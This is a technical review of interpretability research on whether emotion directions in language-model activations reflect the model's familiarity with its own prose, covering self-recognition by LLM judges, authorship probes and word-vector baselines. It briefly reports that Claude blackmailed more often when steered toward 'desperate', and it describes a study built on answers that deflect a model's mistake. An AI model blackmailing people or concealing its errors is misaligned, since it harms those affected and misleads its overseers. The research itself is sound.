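Researchers can measure familiarity in their stimuli and correct for it if it is just low perplexity. But if a model also recognises its own writing in some other way, two sets of texts with the same perplexity can still differ in familiarity. The main evidence on whether models do this comes from studies that use them as judges, in which they tend to rate their own answers too highly.

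In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suspected that language models acting as judges favour their own texts because they recognise them. They showed three chat models pairs of news summaries and asked which was better and, separately, which one the model had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5 percent of the time. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90 percent. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

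That relationship has more than one possible explanation. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, fell on the same line, so training on things other than recognition can also move a model along it. The researchers say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor predictable text, which their own text tends to be. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 percent of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5 percent of cases where they preferred the other model's.

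To test whether judges favour their own answers because they find them more predictable, the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within a group, a judge that favours its own answers because it wrote them should still choose them more often than equally predictable answers by others. For four of the six models they could test, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference. The same four favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did.

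This may not settle the matter, for two reasons. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the test leaves out the model with the strongest self-preference. Predictability also can't be the whole explanation for a model like oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four. Its own answers were more predictable to it and it favoured predictable answers, yet it slightly underrated its own answers compared with human judgments.

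Ackerman and Panickssery tested authorship judgments directly and found that they had almost nothing to do with perplexity. For each pair of texts, they compared the ratio of the two perplexities with the ratio of the probabilities Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned to having written each one. The correlations never exceeded 0.16 and usually had the wrong sign, meaning the model was slightly more likely to claim the less predictable text. In most comparisons, it would have done better by picking the lower-perplexity text.

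The researchers also found that text length had inflated the model's apparent skill. Its summaries were often longer than the others, and it used this difference to identify them. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own summaries from human ones, but it largely lost its ability to tell them from those of other chat models. On one collection, where the human answers were longer, trimming improved the model's score at telling its own answers from human ones.

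Length may be more than a confound here. The base model's judgments also depended on length, but it wrongly attributed the longer texts to someone else. The chat model attributed them correctly, perhaps because it had learned in training how long its own answers tend to be. A researcher who wants to measure familiarity therefore has to decide whether it includes what a model has learned about its own typical output.

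When the model saw one text at a time and was asked whether it was the author, it succeeded on three of four collections, with accuracies between 57 and 66 percent, while the base model did no better than guessing. A model of that size could therefore recognize its own writing this way, but only weakly.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that self-preference is weaker evidence than it once seemed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to the judges' general uncertainty. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that self-preference was no longer significant after allowing for the quality of the work and the strictness of the judge, though labels naming the judge or someone else as the author did change the ratings. Panickssery and colleagues had similarly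 found that swapping labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in one of their two collections, but swapping labels doesn't change how familiar the prose is.

Some self-preference persists in stricter tests. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, so that a judge's mistakes were unambiguous. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it than if an unrelated model had. The bias was considerably stronger when a judge compared two answers side by side, and the researchers suggest that this makes it easier for the judge to identify its own.

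### Two kinds of recognition

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the two sides of the dispute have been measuring different things. One is what they call implicit recognition, in which a model's output entropy responds to surprise whether or not anyone asks who wrote the text. The other is the model's answer when someone does ask, which it reaches in a different way.

They tested this by telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that someone might have written the beginning of its answer, and asking it to decide afterwards whether this had happened. When they gave it the vague request with an opening about haggis already in place, it usually reported an intrusion. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's message with those from the specific request about haggis, so that the user seemed to have asked about haggis. The model stopped reporting an intrusion. Across five subject areas, the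 probability that it would report one was originally between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer. So the model seems to compare the answer with what it had intended to say only when it needs a verdict, rather than detecting the intrusion while reading and storing that result.

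Finally, they split the effect of the replacement into a part within the directions for surprise and entropy and a part outside them. The part within those directions had no effect on the verdict, and the part outside them reproduced the entire change. This fits with the weak correlations that Ackerman and Panickssery found between perplexity and authorship judgments, although their study tested whether a model recognises its own style in a news summary, not whether it notices that someone has changed the topic of an answer.

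This is partly reassuring for concept directions. Nobody asks Claude who wrote the stories when recording its activations, so if Claude makes the comparison only when asked, it can't contribute much to an emotion vector. Implicit recognition is the more likely source of distortion because it needs no question. Removing the surprise direction from a concept vector could still leave some information about authorship in it.

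### Directions that separate one writer from another

One such remainder may be the direction that Ackerman and Panickssery extracted for self-recognition. They took 290 pairs of texts in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had correctly identified both its own text and a human one, and subtracted the mean activations for the human texts from those for the model's own. At the right strength, adding this direction to the model's activations made it claim texts it hadn't written, and subtracting it made the model deny writing its own. Removing the direction from the activations altogether lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50 percent to under 30 percent.

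Some of this signal was present even when the model read plain text with no prompt. Its early layers responded more strongly along the self-recognition direction to its own text than to human text. The base model showed the same pattern although it couldn't recognise its own writing, so the early response probably reflects features of the prose. For the version of the direction that worked best in steering, the difference was reliable but very small.

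This direction is relevant to emotions because of the kinds of text that score highest and lowest on it. Cheerful, conversational passages scored highest, such as one that reassures somebody who has lost control of their personal life. Technical prose and unpleasant text scored lowest, including a post in which an angry forum user tells someone to stop replying. If familiar text tends to be friendly and unfamiliar text tends to be hostile, a direction for "kind" or "hostile" could overlap with familiarity even when the same model wrote every story.

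The overlap could also have the opposite cause, with emotion affecting the measure of familiarity. Chat models write more cheerfully than people on the internet do, so subtracting human text from the model's text yields a direction that includes cheerfulness. The emotion vectors may then be fine. The cosine between the familiarity direction and an emotion vector can't distinguish between the two explanations.

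*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a direction can pick up information about a text's origin. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of Llama-3-8B to separate machine-written from human-written text. The two were clearly separable by layer 6, and 10 to 100 examples were enough for near-best performance. Directions from different collections of text were also similar.

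The results measure how often a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, where guessing would give 0.5. The better method reached 0.90 to 1.00 on sixteen collections, and 0.81 to 0.99 on a kind of text it hadn't seen in training. Human texts also scored higher the more a model had edited them.

On four writing tasks that included summarising and changing a text's style, a detector that used only the likelihood of the text scored between 0.43 and 0.52, while the linear probe scored between 0.90 and 0.98. So the activations contain a good deal of information about who wrote a text beyond how predictable the text is. Matching two sets of stimuli for perplexity therefore doesn't by itself remove the difference between their writers.

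However, Quaremba and colleagues studied machine text in general, using texts from many models. The reader separated GPT-4's text from human text about as well as it separated a Llama model's. These results are consistent with the reader treating its own writing the same way as other machines' writing. Quaremba and colleagues also caution that the direction may reflect confounds and that they haven't shown it to be universal or causal.

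### From a readable signal to a distorted concept

None of these studies shows that familiarity distorted a concept direction. Asvin G. and Lindsey extracted directions for surprise and entropy, Ackerman and Panickssery for authorship, and Quaremba and colleagues for machine-written text. The studies of judges looked at verdicts, and most didn't examine activations. Together, the studies make a distortion plausible, because activations carry information about these properties and at least surprise affects what the model does next. But a model can represent a text's predictability and its sadness in separate directions, and then a probe for one needn't respond to the other.

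The argument also holds only if familiarity differs between the texts being compared. Claude wrote both the sad stories and the calm ones, and whatever they share can cancel when the researcher subtracts one mean from the other. Finding out how much is left would require measuring how well Claude predicts the stories for each of the 171 emotions and checking whether the emotion vectors vary with those differences. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't report such a measurement, and people outside Anthropic can't make it, because both the stories and Claude's activations are private.

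## The case that the direction describes the texts and not the model

Researchers outside Anthropic can still repeat the method with new stories and a model whose weights are public. The results suggest a third answer to what an emotion direction represents. The direction may mostly reflect what the stories contain. If so, any capable model that read them would yield nearly the same direction, and it would matter little whether the model had written them itself.

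The mild form of this argument is that researchers who want to compare models should give them all the same texts. The strong form is that the words in the stories produce much of the result even without a language model to interpret them.

### One set of stories for every model

Adam Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* repeats the Claude study on a different model, the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude. Hollowell found the axes along which Gemma's 171 emotion vectors vary most, and correlated the emotions' positions on those axes with ratings people gave 45 of the emotion words in the 1970s. In Claude, the first axis follows valence and the second follows arousal, which separates agitated states such as rage from quiet ones such as serenity.

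The last column of the table uses only Gemma's fixed vectors for single tokens, before any layer has processed them.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma's token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first axis with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of second axis with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Share of variation on first axis | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
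| Share of variation on second axis | about 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |

With only 45 rated words, the uncertainty is large. The 95 percent interval for Gemma's valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's value. Hollowell doesn't count the arousal match, which looks even closer, as a replication because it isn't stable. In the first 27 layers, arousal matched the first or third axis better than the second. When random sets of 27 emotions replaced the full 171, the median correlation at layer 31 fell to 0.43.

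Sorting Gemma's vectors into ten clusters gave groups much like Claude's, especially for joy, anger and fear. The sorting starts from random points, so it gives somewhat different clusters each time. On a scale where 1 means identical, Gemma's clusters agreed with Claude's at 0.66 on average, and Gemma's clusters from different runs agreed with one another at 0.69.

A model from another company arranged the emotions in nearly the same way, although it hadn't written the stories and had no assistant training. So this arrangement can't require Claude's familiarity with its own prose. Claude's vectors could still contain some of that familiarity, because a modest amount might hardly change the order of 45 words along an axis.

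Hollowell also used 723 documents from other sources to check whether the arrangement was peculiar to Claude's stories. The more similar two emotions' vectors were, the more they tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that point in almost the same direction give almost the same scores on any text, whatever they represent.

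A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), gave the stories to Gemma 2 models of three sizes, each with and without assistant training. For each model, it computed the similarity between every pair of emotion vectors. These tables of similarities agreed at 0.99 or more in all nine comparisons between models.

Hollowell then fitted a map from one model's vectors to another's. The map could rotate and rescale the whole set but couldn't adjust any emotion's vector separately. He fitted it on four fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the vectors for the rest. Over fifteen pairs of models and 171 emotions, only one prediction was closer to another emotion's vector than to the correct one.

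One would expect this if the texts determine the arrangement, but also if the models share the same concepts, which is plausible for six models from one family. In a further test, Hollowell took one model's vectors from half of the story topics and another model's from the other half, and the maps still matched emotions across the models. But a simple comparison of word counts, with no language model, did as well on the same split. It matched about 88 percent of the emotions correctly, and removing the emotions' names made no difference. Success at matching emotions across models is therefore weak evidence that the models share anything beyond the stories' vocabulary.

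### What fixed texts leave open

Hollowell had both models read the same stories instead of letting Gemma write its own, so any difference between their vectors has to come from the models. Suppose Gemma's bored characters wait at bus stops while Claude's stare at spreadsheets. If each model read its own stories, the two boredom vectors would probably differ, and nobody could tell whether the models represent boredom differently or only write about it differently.

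*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* provides some evidence for this concern. Two models read each other's stories as well as their own, and the correlation with arousal depended strongly on which model had written the stories.

Hollowell may have measured only how Gemma reads emotion as Claude writes it, and the paper accepts this. That is fine for comparing two readers, but less useful for learning what boredom is to Gemma. If Gemma associates boredom with bus stops, for example, Claude's stories may never bring out that association. The paper proposes repeating the study with stories by a second model or by people. If the arrangement stayed the same, the paper's conclusions would not have to be limited to emotion as Claude writes it.

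Even when both models process the same texts, Claude's stories are probably more predictable to Claude than to Gemma, and their vectors could differ because of that difference in predictability. If each model wrote its own stories, predictability would be more equal, but the content would change. To separate the effects of predictability and content, a researcher needs to run every model on every model's stories.

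### How much the words alone contain

A language model begins by looking up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. Only afterwards do its layers combine each token with the ones before it. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these embeddings, averaging them over each story in place of the activations. Before cleaning, the vector for "sad" is then

$$v_{\text{sad}} = \sum_w \left(f_w^{\text{sad}} - f_w^{\text{all}}\right) e_w$$

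Here $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, $f_w^{\text{sad}}$ is the token's average share of the sad stories, and $f_w^{\text{all}}$ is its average share of all the stories. The formula uses only how often each token occurs in the stories. Word order has no effect, so "not" in "not happy" adds its own vector but doesn't change the vector for "happy".

Even so, the resulting vectors had a valence correlation of 0.48, two thirds of the value at layer 31. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. Arousal was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18, and Hollowell concludes that "the network has to build arousal for itself".

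In the follow-up, after the vectors were cleaned with the neutral dialogues, the valence correlation from embeddings was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all six Gemma models. Without cleaning, it was 0.38 in the two largest models and below 0.08 in the other four. Hollowell suggests that general properties of the tokens, such as how common they are, dominate the uncleaned vectors of the smaller models.

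Gemma learned its embeddings in training, so they may already contain the model's own representation of each emotion. Elan Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* avoids this problem by using word vectors from outside any large language model. They come from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which record which words appear near each other in large bodies of text. Each word has a single vector of 300 numbers, and a story's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Because a word's vector doesn't change with context ("sharp" has the same one in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit"), Barenholtz treats the results as a lower bound on what word associations can do.

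The emotion test used 709 stories about twelve emotions, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. Barenholtz computed a direction for each emotion from three quarters of the story topics and tested it on 188 stories about the remaining topics. A second kind of direction was the vector for the emotion's name minus the average vector for the other eleven names, which required no stories. The ranges cover the three collections of word vectors.

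| Method | Random story with the emotion outscores a random one without it | Right emotion out of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from stories | 84–88% | 41–51% |
| Direction from the emotion's name | 75–80% | 28–33% |
| Guessing | 50% | 8% |

The stories avoid naming the emotion, but averaging the vectors of words associated with the emotion still identifies it fairly often. A probe that works on these stories may therefore be detecting little more than their vocabulary.

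The method also works on human writing, so it doesn't depend on Qwen writing formulaic stories. Barenholtz tested it on the GoEmotions comments, which have labels for 27 emotions, and got an AUC between 0.79 and 0.82. About a quarter of the comments contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form, and removing them lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. People's choice of words therefore reveals their emotions too, even in short comments.

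These results weaken both of the other positions. Word vectors don't generate text, so what they recover can't come from a model's familiarity with its own prose. It also can't come from a concept that belongs to the probed model. If a researcher shows only that a direction picks out the right emotion in new stories, much of that success can be explained without either the familiarity or the concept.

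### Where language models do better

Barenholtz didn't run a language model on the emotion stories, so we don't know how much better one would do on them. The paper's other comparisons give some idea, including one that concerns a direction for pain that other researchers had extracted from 25 language models, using sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The models separated the pain sentences from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for word vectors.

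The gap was larger for a separate set of sentences about intense but pleasant experiences. Every model's direction reportedly separated these from pain, while the word vectors did so with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. So word associations are good for identifying intense experiences but much worse for separating the painful ones from the pleasant ones.

A probe on Llama-2-7B's activations located half of the test places to within about 760 kilometres. With the best static vectors, one for each place's Wikipedia article, that distance was about 2,450 kilometres. Vectors of this kind did about as well as Llama's activations at predicting the year in which historical figures died.

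Much of the models' advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which might also be possible with richer word associations. Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding can't show that the models have more than such associations, but doesn't rule out that they do.

The same conclusion applies to emotions. If a simple method can pass a test, the test can't prove that a more complex system uses a better method, though it may. Claude has to distinguish "not feeling happy" from "feeling happy" to write a sensible reply, even if a probe could score most stories well without making that distinction.

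### Tests that word vectors cannot take

A collection of word vectors has no output, so there is nothing to steer. Claude blackmailed more often when Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector, which is a fact about Claude that no analysis of the stories' vocabulary could have shown. Barenholtz expects such experiments to provide the best evidence about the models themselves.

Word vectors also can't explain Claude's response to the Tylenol messages. Only the number changes from one message to the next, and a number has the same word vector whether it counts milligrams or steps. To respond to the dose, Claude has to combine the number with what the drug does.

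Steering adds everything a vector contains, so if the "desperate" vector includes words about arrests and unpaid bills, those words may account for part of the effect of steering.

A direction that works well as a probe may also contribute little to what a model does. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted eight emotion directions from GoEmotions comments in two small Qwen models. A classifier given only a tweet's scores on these directions classified the tweet as positive or negative with 89 percent accuracy in the smaller model and 91 percent in the larger.

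The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the models' activations while the models themselves classified tweets. Any large change to a model's activations can hurt its performance, so for comparison they also removed random directions, adjusted so that both removals changed the activations by about the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. For sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

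Khan and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and the models may also encode the same information in other directions, which would make the removed directions look less important than they are. Still, the classifier identified sentiment from these directions with about 90 percent accuracy, while the models seemed to depend on them only slightly.

### How alike one model's stories are

Relying on vocabulary does more harm when the stories cover only a few of the ways a person can be bored or afraid. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that a single model's stories cover a fairly narrow range.

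*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by people and by ten models, all written for the same 44 prompts from a Reddit short-fiction forum. The researchers took the stories in threes and asked which of two was closer in plot to the third. Because there were 53,240 comparisons, they automated the judgments. On a sample of 100, the automated judgments agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time.

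When one of the two candidates came from the same writer as the third story, it would be closer to that story half the time by chance. For nearly all the larger models, it was closer in 80 to 90 percent of cases. For people, it was closer in only 31 percent, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's than with another person's.

The researchers showed each model all the earlier stories and told it to write something as different as possible, but the models' stories remained much more like one another than like human ones. Sampling more randomly had little effect on preference-trained models. The Claude study's prompt also asked for diverse stories, so that request may have achieved less than its designers hoped.

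In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found an extreme case of repetition when they asked four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, for a story without giving a topic. Of the 20,000 stories, 88 percent contained at least one of eleven words, and more than half had a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels. Marcus, the name that recurs in Claude's published emotion stories, appeared in about 9 percent of the stories.

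The emotion studies assign a topic to every story, which should prevent most of the repetition of subjects such as lighthouses. A detailed prompt can also make the texts more varied. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), giving the model an individual biography to write from lowered the average similarity between its texts from 0.68 to 0.58. The AI texts in that study varied more within a genre than the human ones, so the narrowness isn't a fixed property of the models.

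### When an incidental feature looks like the concept

A narrow range of stories can distort a direction even if every story shows the right emotion. Suppose boredom shifts a story's activation by 4 along one axis, and a waiting room shifts it by 6 along another. Suppose also that human writers set 10 percent of their bored stories and 5 percent of their other stories in a waiting room. The difference between the mean activations of the two groups is then (4, 0.05 × 6) = (4, 0.3), which is almost purely boredom.

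Now suppose a model sets 60 percent of its bored stories in waiting rooms and, as before, 5 percent of its other stories there. The difference becomes (4, 0.55 × 6), or (4, 3.3).

| New text | Score with human stories | Score with the model's stories |
|---|---|---|
| A bored character at home, (4, 0) | 3.99 | 3.09 |
| A waiting room where nobody is bored, (0, 6) | 0.45 | 3.82 |

The probe built from the model's stories responds more to the waiting room than to the character's boredom. Testing it on more stories by the same model would do little to reveal the problem, because most of the bored characters there would be in waiting rooms too. Fixed topics reduce the risk because every emotion appears with the same settings, but the model still determines what the characters do in them, so their actions can still differ by emotion.

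*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers searched for the features inside a Llama model that respond most strongly when it reads about an emotion. The top feature for boredom promoted the words "wait", "waiting" and "patience". The words promoted for excitement included "festival", "concert" and "camping", and those for confusion included "street" and "sidewalk". These features represent scenes that often go with the emotions, but the researchers had at first treated them as representing the emotions themselves.

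Gemma's fear vectors may have a similar problem. For each of sixteen vectors, Hollowell found the twenty passages in a large collection of documents where it was most active. The 320 results covered 72 distinct places in the text, and the paper compares the group to "a single racing-heart detector". The overlap could be because the story prompt called for bodily sensations. But fear words are close synonyms, so their vectors should be active in many of the same places even if they represent fear well.

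Writing more stories doesn't solve the problem if one model writes all of them. Suppose each writer has its own habits for each emotion, and let $\rho$ be the correlation, in some incidental feature, between two stories that one writer produces for the same emotion. For estimating how common the feature is across writers in general, $n$ stories by one writer are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

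stories by different writers. In the Claude study, $n$ is 1,200 for each emotion. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for those stories, but if it were as low as 0.1, they would be worth about 10. Twelve writers with 100 stories each would produce the same number of stories, and these would be worth about 110.

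## When familiarity cancels out of a contrast and how to control for it

Subtracting one group's mean from the other's cancels anything the two groups of texts share to the same degree, including how easily the model predicts its own prose. Whether familiarity distorts the resulting direction therefore depends more on whether the groups differ in how familiar they are to the model than on who wrote them.

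### What survives the subtraction

Suppose that a model's average activation on text $i$ is the sum of a concept part, a surprise part and a remainder:

$$a_i = c_i\,u + k\,S_i\,w + r_i$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the concept and $c_i$ is how much of the concept the text contains. $S_i$ is the text's average surprise in nats, $w$ is the direction in which surprise shifts the activations, and $k$ is the size of that shift per nat. Both directions have length 1, and $r_i$ covers everything else, such as topic and length. Subtracting the mean of the texts without the concept from the mean of the texts with it gives

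$$v = (\bar c_+ - \bar c_-)\,u + k\,(\bar S_+ - \bar S_-)\,w + (\bar r_+ - \bar r_-)$$

The overall level of surprise cancels out, so surprise affects the direction only if its average differs between the two groups. Two groups that both average 1 nat yield the same direction as two groups that both average 3 nats. The last term should be small if both groups cover the same topics, though it includes any stock phrase or device that recurs in only one group.

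An example with invented numbers shows how much a gap matters. Suppose the concept and surprise axes are orthogonal, the two groups differ by 1 unit of the concept, each nat of surprise shifts the activation by 2 units, and the remainder is zero. The last two columns give the probe's response to a text with the full unit of the concept and to one that lacks the concept but is 1 nat more surprising than usual.

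| Surprise gap (nats) | Direction | Cosine with the true concept | Response to the concept | Response to 1 nat of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.79 |

Even a probe with a cosine of 0.89 can't distinguish a sad text from one that is 1 nat harder to predict. When the two sets of texts in the contrast differ by 1 nat, the probe responds four times as strongly to a nat of surprise as to sadness. If the sad texts are the more predictable ones, the response to surprise becomes negative, and the probe's sadness score is too low for any text that the model predicts poorly.

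In general, with a concept gap of $\Delta c$ and a surprise gap of $\Delta S$, the cosine is

$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (k\,\Delta S / \Delta c)^2}}$$

The gap can therefore be larger when the concept is strong. To keep the cosine above 0.99 in the example, the gap must stay below 0.07 nats, so the perplexities of the two groups can differ by at most about 7 percent.

Researchers don't usually hold their texts to that standard. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) studies why chat models give much thinner answers when they have to avoid commas or the word "the". It compares the perplexity of full answers that obey such a rule with that of ordinary answers. The ratio was 1.15 for Llama and 1.51 for Mistral, and the paper calls the perplexities "nearly identical" in both cases. That is reasonable for its purpose of ruling out that such answers are too improbable for a model to write.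 But the ratios correspond to gaps of 0.14 and 0.41 nats, which would give cosines of 0.96 and 0.77 in the example. These cosines only illustrate how a modest difference in perplexity can matter, because the shift per nat and the strength of the concept have to be measured on the model in question.

### How large the gap is in common designs

When the probed model wrote both groups of text, most of its familiarity with its own style cancels out of the contrast. A gap can remain if some emotions, such as cheerful ones, are easier for the model to write about than others, such as hostile ones.

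When the overall mean is subtracted from many concept vectors, each vector keeps its own deviation from the average surprise. Suppose there are only three emotions, and their stories average 2.0 nats for "calm", 2.2 for "sad" and 2.7 for "hostile". The overall mean is 2.3, so with the same 2 units per nat, the vectors contain −0.6, −0.2 and +0.8 units of the surprise axis. "Calm" and "hostile" then look more opposed than they are, and two emotions with unusually surprising stories look more alike than they are. If stories about unpleasant emotions are generally more surprising, surprise could also become part of the main axis of variation, which researchers read as pleasantness. A simple check would be to correlate each emotion's average surprise with its position on that axis.

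The mean also depends on which emotions are on the list. *Reading Between The Lines* subtracts the mean over 23 emotions and Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean over 171, so the same emotion can have a different deviation in the two studies. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* doesn't subtract a mean in its formula for an emotion vector, so whatever all the emotion stories share stays in every vector unless a later cleaning step removes it. This shouldn't affect the paper's correlations with pleasantness, because the usual method for finding the main axes starts by subtracting the mean. But steering a model with these vectors would also add the shared part.

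A contrast between self-written and human-written text is much riskier. In Ackerman and Panickssery's study, a model's perplexity on its own news summaries was 0.53 times its perplexity on human ones. That is a gap of 0.63 nats, which gives a cosine of 0.62 in the example. Researchers can end up comparing a model's sad stories with people's calm ones when they assemble a dataset from whatever sources are at hand, though few would do so deliberately.

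The opposite-prompt procedure can produce a large gap although the model writes everything. Suppose a model answers questions under an instruction to be rude, and the researcher removes the instruction before recording activations. The expected surprise of each token is then the uncertainty $H$ with which the model wrote it, plus a penalty $D$ for reading it without the instruction. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions with the instruction differ from its predictions without it. The gap between the two groups is

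$$\Delta S = (H_+ - H_-) + (D_+ - D_-)$$

A polite answer is close to what the model would have written, so its penalty is small, while a rude answer is out of character and has a larger penalty. If both groups have an uncertainty of 0.5 nats and the penalties are 0.8 for rude answers and 0.05 for polite ones (again, invented numbers), the gap between the groups is 0.75 nats and the cosine falls to 0.55. The resulting "rude" direction would partly represent text the model was unlikely to write.

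Leaving the instruction in place sets both penalties to zero. Only the difference in uncertainty remains, and it may not be zero, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found that output entropy was lowest when a model reads and writes as the default assistant. But the activations can then also contain information about the instruction itself, so the direction might represent having been told to be rude.

Papers often don't make clear whether the system prompt was still in the context when the researchers recorded the activations. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) samples up to 500 answers per group from Qwen3.5-9B and averages over the tokens of the answer, excluding those of the system prompt and the question. Excluding an instruction from the average doesn't remove it from the context, and the activations on the answer still depend on everything before them. Wu and Henriksson store each answer with its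 question, and their notation doesn't include the system prompt. The same is true of *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), which extracts a direction for honesty from 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the model has made a mistake, and the two system prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report it truthfully or to deflect.

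To check whether steering makes text unnatural, Herbster and colleagues measure the average surprise of a steered answer's first 50 tokens under the unsteered model, given the honest prompt. They could run the same calculation on the honest and deceptive answers from which they extract the direction, using the context the model had when they recorded its activations. This would show how much the two sets of answers differ in surprise.

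Familiarity is hardest to separate when the concept is the model's own default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and again in their default character. They subtracted the mean over the roles from the mean of the default answers. The models wrote both groups of answers, but the default answers are presumably the most natural for them, so the groups likely differ in familiarity.

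Two findings count against a purely self-related explanation. The main axis of variation among the roles, which Lu and colleagues computed without using the difference from the default, had a cosine above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of every model. When the base version of Gemma read answers written by the assistant-trained version, the two versions' main axes were nearly identical. However, both versions probably find a consultant's prose more predictable than a ghost's, so general predictability could still contribute. Removing its effect might also be a mistake, since writing in the most familiar way may be part of a model's being in its default character.

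### When equal surprise is not enough

All of this assumes that surprise shifts activations in the same direction whoever wrote the text. But Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the directions for surprise on a chat model's own answers were nearly orthogonal to those for surprise on another model's answers.

If that holds generally, two groups of text by different writers can differ even when their average surprise is equal. Suppose both groups average 1 nat, but surprise shifts the activations along one axis for self-written text and along another for human-written text, at 2 units per nat. The difference of means is then (1, 2, −2), with the concept on the first axis. Its length is 3 and its cosine with the concept is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.45 from a one-nat gap in the simpler model. When one model writes both groups, the two shifts lie on the same axis and cancel as before.

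Familiarity may also change how the model encodes the concept itself. Sadness might shift the activations along (1, 0) in the model's own stories but along (0.8, 0.6) in stories written by people. A contrast between self-written groups would then recover (1, 0), with no surprise gap between the groups, but the shift that sadness causes in human-written stories would measure only 80 percent of its full size along that direction. None of the controls below can detect this when every text comes from the same writer. Detecting it requires an experiment in which several models each read text from several writers, including themselves.

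Even with one writer, average surprise may be too coarse a measure. Asvin G. and Lindsey averaged activations by level of surprise, and the averages lie along a curve, so two texts with the same average surprise can have different average activations. For example, a text in which every token has a surprise of 1 nat has the same average surprise as one in which half the tokens have 0 nats and half have 2. If one coordinate of the curve equals the square of the surprise, that coordinate averages 1 in the first text and 2 in the second.

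Surprise may not account for all of familiarity either. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest, based on their experiments with personas, that a model's confidence depends both on how likely the context is and on how much weight similar contexts had in training. Two passages could be equally likely but differ in that weight, and the equation above has no term for it.

### Choosing texts with equal surprise

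Matching is the most direct control. The researcher computes the probed model's average surprise on each text, in the context in which the model will read it, and keeps only texts that have a counterpart with similar surprise in the other group. This removes the average difference in surprise between the groups, and the researcher doesn't need to know where surprise lies in the activations. Matching doesn't remove other traces of the writer, and Quaremba and colleagues found that activations contain many such traces beyond what likelihood reveals.

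Matching answers on surprise can also change the concept. If rude answers average 1.5 nats of surprise and polite ones 0.8, the researcher has to keep the most predictable rude answers and the least predictable polite ones. The most predictable rude answers are probably the mildest, so matching reduces the difference in rudeness along with the difference in surprise, and the cosine may not improve.

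When the groups barely overlap, some texts have no good counterpart. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) has a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. It probes the vectors that a small model, Pythia-160M, uses to convert activations into words, to test whether they reflect categories of meaning. It compares the tokens in each category with random tokens of the same frequency, length, vector size and type, and relaxes the match if no such token exists. Tokens with rare combinations of these properties therefore get the poorest matches. In a study of emotions, the poorest matches would be for the most and least surprising texts, where matching matters most.

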